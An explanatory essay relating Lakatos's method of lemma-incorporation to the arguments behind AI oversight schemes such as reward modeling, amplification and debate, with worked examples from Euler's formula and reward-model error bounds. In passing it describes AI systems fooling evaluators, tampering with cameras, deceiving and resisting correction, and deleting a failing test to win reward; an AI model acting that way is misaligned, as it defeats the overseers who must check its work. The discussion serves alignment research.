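# Lemma-incorporation: turning counterexamples into explicit assumptions of AI oversight schemes

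## Oversight schemes and the arguments offered for them

Lemma-incorporation is a way of repairing an argument after a counterexample by finding the step that the counterexample breaks and making it an explicit condition of the conclusion. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described the method in mathematics. Oversight schemes are procedures for training or checking an AI system with judgments from people who cannot fully check its work. Researchers who design these schemes have repaired their own arguments in much the same way, though they seem not to use Lakatos's term, and the comparison is an interpretation of what they did.

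Three papers from 2018 set out reward modeling, amplification and debate, the oversight schemes most relevant to this report. All three start from the same difficulty with training on human judgments.

### Learning from human judgments

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and shifts toward outputs that receive higher rewards. A short program can compute the reward for chess or arithmetic, but nobody knows how to write such a program for most useful work, so developers ask people instead. A person picks the better of two outputs, and training pushes the model toward the kind of output that people pick.

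Strictly, the model learns to produce work that people approve of, which is good enough as long as people can tell good work from bad. *Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on research at OpenAI in late 2019, describes what happens when they cannot. In its example, a layperson hires a physicist and pays according to how good the answers look, so the physicist has no reason to work at getting them right. The report also describes an agent in a 3D simulator that learned the wrong movements because they looked right in the flat video clip that the evaluators watched.

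Reviewing a large pull request (a proposed code change) raises the same problem. A reviewer might have one afternoon to check several thousand changed lines before they go into a product. She can see whether the code is tidy and the tests pass, but she will probably miss that it mishandles an input nobody thought to try. If her approval is the reward, a model gets as much reward for a change with a well-hidden fault as for a correct one, and more if the faulty change looks neater.

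*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes some tasks as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and securing a large computer network. Overseers could in principle judge decisions by their outcomes, but economic growth takes years to measure. Users' reported satisfaction is faster to measure, but a model that maximizes it may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances.

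### Reward modeling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed to separate learning what the user wants from learning how to do it. A reward model learns what the user wants by training to predict human judgments. It then scores the behavior of a second model, the agent. Researchers had already trained game-playing agents on learned rewards. Leike and colleagues asked whether the approach could also work for agents more capable than their users.

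For the code change, engineers compare pairs of changes and mark the better one. The reward model learns to predict their marks. The coding model then writes far more changes than any team could read, and the reward model scores every one, while the engineers continue to judge fresh samples to keep the reward model up to date. The engineers judge only finished changes, so reinforcement learning has to work out which of the many small decisions in a change made it good.

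Set out in steps, the case runs as follows. The arrangement is a reconstruction; the two assumptions are the authors' own.

*Claim: an agent trained on the scores of a reward model will behave as its user intends.*

1. Some reward function exists whose highest-scoring behavior is the behavior the user wants.
2. A model can learn that function from the user's feedback. (Assumption 1: "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy.")
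3. The user can give this feedback even on tasks that the user could not carry out. (Assumption 2: for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior.")
4. Reinforcement learning produces an agent whose behavior scores highly on the learned function.

The existence of a suitable reward function has a two-line proof. Take the set of all histories, meaning complete records of what the agent observed and did, in which the agent behaves well. If the set is not empty, define a reward that the agent receives exactly when its history belongs to the set, and any agent that maximizes this reward will behave well. The proof doesn't show how to find the function. The paper relies on Assumption 1 for that and supports it by analogy with people, most of whom learn what others want, and with machine learning systems, which have learned from labeled pictures to tell cats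 from dogs without anyone defining either animal. It also lists what a real reward model would need, including enough capacity, an amount of data that is practical to collect, and correct generalization.

Assumption 2 has a counterpart in the theory of computation. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but checking a proposed trip only requires following it once. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, and Leike and colleagues count this in favor of their assumption. They also name an exception,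 which is questions with only two possible answers, such as "Is this change safe to merge?" Checking a bare "yes" is no easier than working out the answer. They therefore suggest asking for an explanation along with the answer, since explanations are usually easier to check than to produce.

Some work is too hard for an evaluator to judge without help. For such work, the authors propose recursive reward modeling. The user first trains an assistant on an easier task, such as summarizing what a code change does, and then judges the coding model with the assistant's help. The coding model can then help judge the next model. The authors argue that if errors do not accumulate, confidence in each agent carries over to its successor, much as in a proof by induction. They do not promise that this will work, and they warn readers in a disclaimer not to treat the proposal as a plan that achieves alignment.

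### Amplification

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as an instance of iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI had published a month earlier. Amplification answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones for AI assistants, then trains a model to imitate the whole process.

A decomposition is a set of subquestions whose answers together settle the original question. Suppose the question is again whether to merge the code change. An engineer who can't answer it directly may still know to ask which functions now behave differently, whether any other part of the program depends on the old behavior, and what happens when the input is empty. Copies of the current model answer these subquestions, and the engineer uses their answers to decide whether to merge.

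Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the model, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team that H forms with several copies of X. At the start X answers at random, so H in effect works alone and gets only the easy questions right. X learns to copy those answers. H can then give the easy parts of slightly harder questions to X, and X learns to answer those questions too. X is always trained to match a team slightly better than itself, and the team improves as X does. To save H's time, another model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and takes over most of that work. If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it need not reason in the same steps as the team.

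*Claim: repeated amplification produces a model that answers questions no person could answer or check, by the standards the person applied when combining the answers.*

1. A person can split a hard question into easier subquestions and combine the answers into a good one.
2. A person who coordinates several copies of the model does better than a single copy.
3. The model can learn to give directly the answers that the team reached together.
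4. Repeating the cycle carries the model from easy questions to hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a team of copies of the model does better than a single copy. The advantage can be small, since ten copies that together do 10 percent better than one would still give the model something to learn. They point out that human organizations often outdo individuals, and that a person coordinating copies of a model has no conflicting interests or office politics to manage. In their example, they split a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system into usefulness, cost and risk, then split those further, down to interest rates on debt and the routes that particular groups of riders use. Weighing these against each other takes value judgments, which they hope X will learn from how H does the weighing.

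The experiments in the paper are much simpler. In one of five tasks, the model sees a fixed shuffle of 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after many repetitions. The question of where an item is after 40 shuffles splits into two: where it is after 20, and where an item in that place goes after 20 more. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. The program that did the splitting had to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 calls per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. So a model can learn from a team's answers, round after round, without seeing the correct answers to the hard questions. But a hand-written program stood in for the person, and the paper acknowledges that the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. It adds that the questions used in training must cover the subquestions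 that come up along the way as well as the questions anyone cares about.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) write in *AI safety via debate* that they found the debate scheme while trying to understand amplification better. Debate trains two AI systems to argue before a judge who is weaker than either. Both systems see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The systems choose their own answers, which may be the same. After training, users can take the opening answer and skip the debate.

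*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a code change. One system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The writer defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and claims that the library does not do what the writer says. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the product runs a different version. A person can quickly look up the version without understanding the change. A debate like this is recursive because each round moves to one disputed subclaim.

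*Claim: two systems trained to win debates will give true and useful answers to questions that their judge could not settle alone.*

1. Any argument for a false answer contains a false step.
2. The opponent can find that step and challenge it. (The authors' central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.")
3. The dispute narrows, round by round, to a point that the judge can check and will judge correctly.
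4. Honesty is therefore the best strategy, and self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, brings the debaters close to best play.

Irving and colleagues treat their central claim as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Their proofs concern an idealized version of debate, in which a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the human judge. The debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally, an assumption that Brown-Cohen and colleagues later called too strong.

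A polynomial-time judge H working alone can settle the problems in P. If one system proposes a solution x to a question q and the judge only has to check it, the pair can settle the problems in NP. If a second system then replies with an objection y, the first system wins if there is some x that the judge accepts whatever the objection, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Formulas of this kind are believed to cover harder problems than NP does, and each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". The paper's theorem is that when the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because it was already known that every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula. One problem in PSPACE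 is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

Counting primes, an example from the paper, illustrates the result. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose Alice, the first debater, claims 173. She must also give a figure for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is false. Bob, her opponent, points to a false one, Alice splits that half, and after ten halvings they are arguing about a single number. The judge tests whether it is prime, and otherwise only adds and subtracts. For numbers of up to 300 digits, a full count is infeasible, but the same debate takes about a thousand halvings.

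The example also shows two separate guarantees. Completeness means that an honest system can win with a true answer. If Alice says 172 and splits it correctly, Bob has no false figure to point to. Soundness means that a dishonest system cannot profit from a false answer, because a false total always leaves a false half for Bob to attack. A scheme can have one without the other. A code review that rejects everything is sound but useless, because it also rejects correct code, while a review without soundness lets broken code be merged.

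Irving and colleagues present the link to complexity theory as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They take from it the lesson that the judge's weakness need not limit the debaters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, for any problem this kind of debate can settle, the number of steps the judge has to examine need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length.

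The experiment in "AI safety via debate" used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture, and with random pixels it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit named in advance, the judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9 percent of the pictures. That figure fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest debater did not have to name a digit in advance, so the commitment accounted for much of the benefit. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them, whereas debaters using words can make false statements.

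In 2026 the three schemes are at very different stages. Learned judgments are part of everyday practice. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that developers still rely heavily on human labels or AI ratings to assign rewards for work that no program can mark, such as creative writing. Amplification has moved much less, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed it among techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. Researchers are now testing debate in experiments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected verdicts from 507 human judges and from AI judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate before a weaker AI judge to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems.

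## Lemma-incorporation in mathematics and in alignment research

Each argument for reward modeling, amplification or debate consists of a claim and a few steps that should lead to it. If the claim turns out to be false in some case, something is wrong with the steps, and whoever made the argument has to decide what to change. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) and the articles that continued it examine how mathematicians make that decision. The articles are a conversation between a teacher and a class about a single theorem. The pupils raise objections that real mathematicians had raised, in a tidier order, and footnotes give the actual history.

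### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Let V be its number of vertices (corners), E its number of edges and F its number of faces. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base, gives 4 − 6 + 4 = 2. Leonhard Euler noticed the pattern in 1750, tested it on prisms, pyramids and other solids, and conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron.

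Augustin-Louis Cauchy offered a proof in 1811. It starts by imagining the solid as a hollow shell of thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest of the shell flat on a blackboard. The edges may bend, but the shell has lost only the one face, so the formula holds for the solid if V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total V − E + F stays the same. The cube's five remaining faces need five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
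3. Take the triangles away one by one. Each time, either one edge and one face disappear, or two edges, one vertex and one face. The total stays the same both ways.

The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The total never changed, so it was also 1 for the flat network, and putting the missing face back makes it 2.

Many nineteenth-century mathematicians thought this settled the matter. Ernest de Jonquières still wrote in 1890 that Cauchy had put the formula beyond doubt. Lakatos's teacher makes a weaker claim, using the word "proof" for a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into lemmas, the steps that the argument relies on. He thinks this is useful even if the conjecture is false, because critics can then attack three statements instead of one.

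A pupil objects to the removal step. If she takes a triangle from the middle of the flattened cube, one face disappears but no edge or vertex does, because they also belong to the neighboring triangles. The total drops by one, so the lemma is false, but Euler's formula is still true of the cube. Lakatos calls a case that refutes a step of the argument a local counterexample, whether or not it also refutes the conclusion. A global counterexample refutes the conclusion itself.

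The teacher changes the lemma so that it covers only triangles on the boundary of the network. The pupil then removes eight of the cube's ten triangles in an order that leaves the last two disconnected. The eighth triangle lies on the boundary, but removing it takes away two edges and no vertex. The teacher falls back on a weaker lemma, that the triangles can be removed in some order that never changes the total. According to Lakatos, the first proof that such an order exists, for polyhedra that pass the flattening step, dates from 1941.

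Nobody in the class restricts the theorem at this point. Making the original lemma a condition would have limited the theorem to the tetrahedron, the only solid whose flat network has no inner triangles. When a counterexample is local but not global, Lakatos recommends replacing the false lemma with a better one.

### Two counterexamples and the conditions they add

A cube with a smaller cubic hollow sealed inside it is a global counterexample to Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. Its outer and inner surfaces each have 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, so V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier described this solid in 1812–13, after seeing crystals in a friend's collection that enclosed other crystals.

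Cauchy's proof fails for the hollow cube because one of its lemmas says that any polyhedron will stretch flat once it has lost a face. If you cut a face out of the cube's outer surface, that surface opens out, but the inner one is still a closed box and will not lie flat. Cutting the inner surface instead leaves the outer one closed. The lemma is therefore the guilty lemma, meaning the step that the global counterexample shows to be false.

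One pupil wants to scrap the conjecture and start again. The teacher keeps the proof and restricts the conjecture to the solids for which the flattening step works. He calls a polyhedron "simple" if it will stretch flat after losing a face, and restates the theorem:

*For every simple polyhedron, V − E + F = 2.*

In the dialogue, the teacher does this in reply to a different solid, a picture frame. A frame with four mitred corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Its surface is like that of an inner tube, and cutting out one face does not let it lie flat. The new condition also excludes the hollow cube and a pair of tetrahedra that share an edge, for which 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Tunnels, cavities and joined solids all fail at the same step, so the teacher needs only one condition where someone listing exceptions would need a separate entry for each.

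The next counterexample, which Lakatos calls the crested cube, is a cube with a smaller cube in the middle of its top face. Together the two cubes have 16 vertices and 24 edges. The small cube has five exposed faces and the large one has six, including the top face, which is now a square ring around the small cube's base. So V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 11 = 3.

The crested cube is simple, since it will stretch flat once the bottom face is removed, but it fails at the triangulation step. A line from the ring's outer edge to its inner edge does not divide the ring, just as one cut through a rubber band does not make two pieces. The line adds an edge but no face, so V − E + F drops by one. This accounts for the whole discrepancy, because the flat network starts at 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, the first line across the ring brings it down to 1, and the rest of the proof then works as usual.

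A pupil called Beta suggests restricting the theorem to simple polyhedra with triangular faces. That would get rid of the crested cube, but it would get rid of the ordinary cube as well. The teacher tells him that he has misidentified the lemma. The proof never needed the faces to be triangles at the start. It needed each diagonal to cut a face in two. The teacher calls a face "simply connected" if every diagonal does so, and adds this to the theorem:

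*For every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected, V − E + F = 2.*

How good the condition is depends on how well the failure was diagnosed. Beta and the teacher considered the same counterexample and the same step, but Beta's version would have excluded most of the solids for which the formula is true.

### Hidden lemmas

A cylinder has three faces (top, bottom and the curved side), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F = 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. The pupil who brings it up points out that it satisfies every definition the class has accepted so far and both conditions of the improved theorem. It is simple because the rest will stretch flat once the bottom is removed. Its faces are also simply connected by the teacher's definition, which requires every diagonal to divide its face. A diagonal joins two vertices and the cylinder has none, so it has no diagonal that could violate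 this condition. A topologist today would object that the curved side is a ring, like the top of the crested cube, but the teacher's condition mentions only diagonals.

The theorem is therefore false of the cylinder, although the cylinder meets every stated condition. Gregory Currie explains that when a counterexample is global but not local, the stated premises do not establish the conclusion, so the argument must rely on a further lemma that nobody has written down. Here the lemma is easy to find by trying to carry out the proof. With the bottom removed, the flat network is a disc inside a ring. The next step is to draw diagonals until every face is a triangle, but the network has no diagonals to draw. Cauchy's argument therefore needs faces that diagonals can divide into triangles. Stating this as a condition excludes the cylinder for a reason that comes from the proof.

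Currie writes the change in symbols. The original conjecture, that every polyhedron (P) satisfies Euler's formula (Q), is ∀x(Px → Qx). The improved theorem is ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ combines all the premises the proof uses. A hidden lemma is a premise missing from P′.

Alpha, the pupil who defends the improved theorem, says that everyone had understood the missing condition all along. Gamma, who found the cylinder, replies that before the cylinder nobody could have imagined the condition being false, and that Alpha is rewriting history. Lakatos gives a real example. In 1869 J. C. Becker pointed out that Cauchy had tacitly taken all polyhedra to be simple, and called this an error. Ernst Steinitz later insisted that mathematicians could not have overlooked that the theorem had exceptions. Lakatos sides with Becker and Gamma. His rule is to state hidden lemmas openly, so that others can see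 what the theorem used to claim and why it changed.

Almost any restriction will exclude a given counterexample, so the lemma added to the theorem has to be one that the proof uses. One pupil observes that requiring at least 17 edges would exclude the cylinder. But that rule would also exclude the cube, which has 12, and no step of the proof depends on the rule.

The class never agrees on how many lemmas to make conditions of the theorem. Delta wants to include all of them. Alpha objects that this would include trivial arithmetic, and wants only the lemmas that somebody has refuted. Gamma would include any lemma that is not obviously true, but that rule would have left out the lemma that the cylinder refutes, because it had seemed obvious that diagonals can cut any face into triangles. Later Alpha complains that stranger and stranger counterexamples will keep making the theorem longer and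 clumsier without end. Gamma thinks the counterexamples may run out one day, but that nobody will know when they have.

### Uniform convergence

Some mathematicians doubted that the method would work outside the study of polyhedra, where counterexamples are easy to picture. *Proofs and Refutations* (Lakatos, 1976) includes a second case that should answer them. However, John Worrall and Elie Zahar, who edited the book after Lakatos's death, warn that its history of Cauchy's work needed more research.

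A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps. In 1821 Cauchy claimed that when an infinite series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. A modern textbook counterexample is the series x + (x² − x) + (x³ − x²) + … for x between 0 and 1. The first n terms add up to xⁿ, which is continuous. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks toward 0 for every x below 1 but stays at 1 when x = 1, so the sum of the series jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is not continuous.

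The natural proof of Cauchy's claim compares the sum at two neighboring points in three steps: from the full sum at one point to the sum of the first n terms there, then to the sum of the first n terms at the other point, and then to the full sum at that point. Each step should change the value only slightly if n is large enough and the points are close enough together. The hidden lemma is that a single n is large enough at every point. The counterexample has no such n. Bringing xⁿ within 0.1 of its limit takes n = 22 at x = 0.9, n = 230 at x = 0.99 and n = 2,302 at x = 0.999.

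Philipp Seidel identified this lemma in 1847. A series converges uniformly if, for any margin of error, the total of its first n terms is within that margin of the full sum for all x at once whenever n is large enough. The theorem is true if uniform convergence is added as a condition. But a condition that makes a proof work can still exclude cases in which the conclusion is true, and some series that do not converge uniformly have continuous sums. If the first n terms add up to xⁿ(1 − xⁿ), for example, the full sum is 0 for every x from 0 to 1, although each of these totals reaches ¼ somewhere in that range.

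Lakatos thought Seidel was probably the first to state the general rule that when a global counterexample appears, one should find a lemma it refutes and add that lemma to the theorem as a condition. According to David Corfield's comment under *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (Corfield, 2009), Lakatos thought nobody had found the flaw sooner because mathematicians of the previous generation expected truth to follow from clear first principles, so they had no reason to recheck a proof that had already convinced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) quotes Lakatos's view that in 1847 it was revolutionary to think a proof could be "respectable without being flawless."

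### Lakatos's stages and two other responses

The 1976 book sums up the method in seven stages, which Corfield quotes in full. In paraphrase:

1. Someone makes a conjecture.
2. Someone offers a rough proof, which breaks the conjecture into lemmas.
3. Global counterexamples appear.
4. Mathematicians re-examine the proof and find the guilty lemma, which may have been hidden or misidentified. They state it and make it a condition of the conjecture.
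5. They check whether the same lemma, or the new concept that came out of it, plays a part in the proofs of other theorems.
6. They check the results that people had drawn from the original conjecture.
7. The counterexamples become examples of something new, and open up new fields of inquiry.

Lemma-incorporation is stage 4, and the later stages deal with its consequences. People had concluded from Euler's formula that there are only five regular solids. Johannes Kepler had already described a spiky solid with twelve identical star-shaped faces, which he called the urchin. Its V − E + F is 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. If star-shaped faces are allowed, the urchin is also a regular solid, and the list of five is incomplete. The picture frame is an example of stage 7. Topologists now use V − E + F to classify surfaces. The value is 2 for a surface like a ball's, 0 for a surface with one hole through it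 and −2 for a surface with two. Lakatos accepted that real history may depart from the pattern, and Corfield doubts that any single pattern describes what mathematicians do.

Lakatos contrasts lemma-incorporation with monster-barring and exception-barring. Monster-barring keeps the wording of the theorem and changes what the words mean. Delta answers the hollow cube by declaring that a polyhedron is a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, and he adds another clause to the definition after each new counterexample. Alpha asks him sarcastically why he doesn't just define a polyhedron as something that satisfies Euler's formula. Exception-barring accepts the counterexamples and narrows the claim to exclude them, with little or no attention to the proof. Beta first lists the exceptions he knows, finds that he has missed some, and retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no dents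 or holes. That excludes an L-shaped block, even though the block satisfies the formula (12 − 18 + 8 = 2) and no step of Cauchy's proof depends on convexity. In 1826, Niels Henrik Abel responded similarly to the trouble with continuous functions by restricting the suspect theorems to power series. Lemma-incorporation also narrows the claim, but it uses the failed step of the proof to set the new boundary.

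The same choices come up when an oversight scheme fails. Suppose a team claims that code is safe to merge if a trained reviewer has approved it, and a reviewer then approves a change that breaks a distant part of the program. The team would be monster-barring if it said she can't have been properly trained, and exception-barring if it limited the claim to changes of under a hundred lines. In lemma-incorporation, the team looks for the step that failed. It may find that it had assumed a reviewer can see everything a change affects. It can then claim only that approval is reliable when she can. The revised claim still covers a long change whose effects are all in plain view, but excludes a three-line change to a setting that the whole program uses. The team can also measure how often reviewers see everything a change affects.

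### Christiano's research method

In 2021, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original papers on amplification and debate, described a way of working much like that of Lakatos's classroom. He alternates between thinking of an algorithm for training AI systems and a plausible story about how it would fail. He is most concerned about a failure he calls egregious misalignment, in which a system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. He also rules out uncompetitive algorithms, whose systems could not keep up with those trained without such precautions.

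A single plausible story of failure is enough to rule an algorithm out, even if the events in it are unlikely. Christiano uses this strict standard because nobody knows what future models will learn or how they will generalize, and an algorithm with no plausible failure should work regardless. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is also quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. He put the chance of finding an algorithm that meets the standard at 25 to 50 percent.

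His own examples build on one another. A system that learns from human ratings might tamper with the cameras through which people watch it, so he considered giving the people AI assistants, as in amplification and debate. He then thought of knowledge that the assistants could not reach by splitting up questions, so he moved on to imitative generalization, which searches for a description of the world that a person can understand and use to predict data, such as the next camera image. If the description is good enough, the person should be able to tell from it whether someone has tampered with the camera.

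In Christiano's story against this scheme, a system models the world atom by atom. To predict the camera images as well as the system does, a description would have to include all the facts about atoms. Facts about people and cameras would make the description longer without improving its predictions. A search that prefers simpler descriptions would therefore leave out what the person needs to know.

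The story contradicted itself, because the computer is part of the world it would have to simulate, and no computer can run a detailed simulation of the atoms in a world that includes itself. Christiano replaced it with a version that had the same consequence without the contradiction. A system has to reason about some things in broad terms, but those terms could still be finer-grained than human ones, or just alien to people. He concluded that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the scheme.

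Christiano usually responds to a failure story by changing the algorithm. This has no close parallel in Lakatos, whose mathematicians can change a theorem but can't change a cube to fit it. Rejecting an inconsistent story is like finding that the solid in a supposed counterexample cannot exist. When every algorithm he can think of seems to fail, Christiano goes back over the stories in more detail. He may then add an assumption about the world that would make alignment possible and set aside the stories in which it is false.

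Only adding an assumption resembles lemma-incorporation, and only when the argument for the algorithm already relied on that assumption, so that adding it makes a hidden lemma explicit. An assumption whose only merit is ruling out an awkward story is closer to exception-barring, or to the rule about 17 edges.

Here too the Lakatosian label is an interpretation, since Christiano did not use it in describing his method.

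### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano had discussed his example of an added assumption two years earlier, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The name comes from a game theory argument, which shows, for example, that the second player in tic-tac-toe has no strategy that always wins. If such a strategy existed, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and follow it. An extra mark never hurts, so the first player would win too, which is impossible because both players cannot win.

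Christiano imagines a world in which unaligned AI controls 1 percent of all resources and humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that humans would then decide what happens to at least 99 percent of the universe's resources in the long run. He takes an argument for this from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each with 1 percent of the resources and the AI's skill at gaining influence. Nothing then favors the AI over any single group, so it should finish with only 1 percent of the total.

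The argument depends on each group being as good at gaining influence as the AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to shape the distant future, people with similar resources could do something equivalent and gain a similar amount of influence. The influence also has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

The strategy-stealing assumption matters to oversight because a scheme could work as its designers hoped and people could still lose. Suppose the scheme produces AI systems that do what people want and are as capable as any rival, but an unaligned system releases a disease that kills people and leaves machines unharmed. People cannot usefully copy that plan. This is a global counterexample to the claim that capable, well-behaved AI is enough to secure humanity's future, and the guilty lemma is that people can match whatever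 the other side does. Adding the strategy-stealing assumption makes the claim conditional. The disease is still a danger, but it is no longer evidence against the training scheme, and protecting people from it becomes a separate problem.

One objection to the assumption is that an unaligned AI finds its plans by pursuing a fixed goal, while a system that only helps people has no such goal and so cannot find plans the same way. Christiano replied that the assumption is about exactly this, since it says that a good plan for achieving some long-term goal can be translated into a good plan for gaining flexible influence. He was interested in how the translation might fail. Another objection is that a system that respects its users' immediate wishes is constrained by their mistakes. They could, for example, reject a subtle strategy because they do not understand it. Deferring to them more may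 therefore make it harder for them to match a rival that defers to nobody.

The comparison with geometry fails here. Cauchy's theorem remains useful for the polyhedra that are simple, even though others are not. But there is only one world, and if the strategy-stealing assumption is false in it, a claim that depends on the assumption gives no assurance.

Christiano compares his method to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. Suppose a bank sends a customer "yes" or "no" using a cipher that anyone can use to encrypt messages and that always encrypts a word the same way. An eavesdropper can encrypt both words herself and see which one matches, without breaking the cipher. Cryptographers eventually turned the lesson of such stories into a definition. A cipher is semantically secure if seeing the encrypted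 message gives an eavesdropper with realistic computing power essentially no help in working out what it says. Like uniform convergence, the concept named what earlier arguments had been missing.

He admits that his stories are harder to specify than the examples computer scientists usually work with. A theorist who says that an algorithm is slow on some network can write down the whole network, but nobody can write down a whole world, so whether a story is plausible is partly a matter of judgment. He also does not expect a proof of safety. He hopes at most for a convincing argument that depends on quantities researchers can measure and survives some years of attempts to find a failure. One such quantity is cost, since it matters a great deal whether training a system safely costs 1.01 times or 101 times as much as training it unsafely.

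## Why a reward model that is accurate in training can mislead later

The argument for reward modeling assumes that the reward model is accurate. Accuracy is an average over some set of examples, and the obvious set to use is the training data. That suggests a simple claim:

*If a reward model's average error on its training data is small, a policy that maximizes its scores will be nearly as good as the best policy.*

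Low error on the training data is reassuring by itself only if the reward model stays accurate when it judges later policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained model's way of answering prompts. Leike and colleagues did not claim that this accuracy would carry over, since they listed correct generalization as a separate requirement.

### A small error and a large loss

Suppose a coding model can respond to a request in 1,000 ways, all equally common in the training data. The reward model correctly scores 999 of them at 0.5. The last response deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug and is worth 0, but the reward model scores it at 1. The average error is only 0.001, so the reward model would look almost perfect on a sample of the same data. But an optimizer picks the response with the highest score, which is worth 0, when any other response is worth 0.5.

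This is a global counterexample. Trying to prove the claim shows where it goes wrong. Let π* be the best policy and π̂ the policy with the highest score. Write V for a policy's average true worth and S for its average score. The loss from choosing π̂, which researchers call regret, splits into three parts:

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − S(π*)] + [S(π*) − S(π̂)] + [S(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket is never positive, since π̂ has the highest score. The loss is therefore at most the reward model's error on the best policy plus its error on the chosen one. Both errors would have to be small for the claim to hold, but a small average error on the training data doesn't guarantee that either is. The hidden lemma is that the error stays small on the policy that optimization selects, and in the example that error is 1.

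To make the lemma a condition, suppose no policy may choose an action more than C times as often as the data does. Each action's error then counts at most C times as much under the policy as in the data, so each of the two errors is at most C times the average error ε:

*If no policy may choose an action more than C times as often as the training data does, the loss compared with the best permitted policy is at most 2Cε.*

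With C = 10, the policy can choose the bad action at most 1 percent of the time. The bound is 2 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.02, and the actual loss is 0.005. Raising C to 1,000 lets the policy choose the bad action every time and raises the bound to 2. That bound is uninformative, because the loss cannot exceed 1 when every action is worth between 0 and 1.

Correcting the score of the one bad action would also remove the counterexample, but that would be exception-barring, and the next overrated action would bring the problem back. The limit on C comes from the proof and covers overrated actions that nobody has found yet. However, it also restricts how often a policy can choose unusually good actions. If one action were worth 1 and the rest 0.5, a policy limited to C = 10 could choose the best action only 1 percent of the time and would average 0.505.

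The condition also excludes harmless cases, as uniform convergence does. If the reward model scored one action at 0 when it was worth 0.5, an optimizer would ignore that action and lose nothing, whatever the value of C. Only overrating makes an optimizer more likely to choose an action. Pessimistic methods therefore lower the score of any action that is rare in the data. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares these methods with optimizers that use the scores unadjusted. A pessimistic method needs data that covers only the best policy, rather than every policy the optimizer might choose. But it has to know how often each action occurs in the data, and it needs a useful upper limit on how badly the reward model could fit the truth.

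### How overoptimization develops

Language models can produce far more than 1,000 responses, and training gradually shifts them toward high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effects of this shift. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human labelers and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

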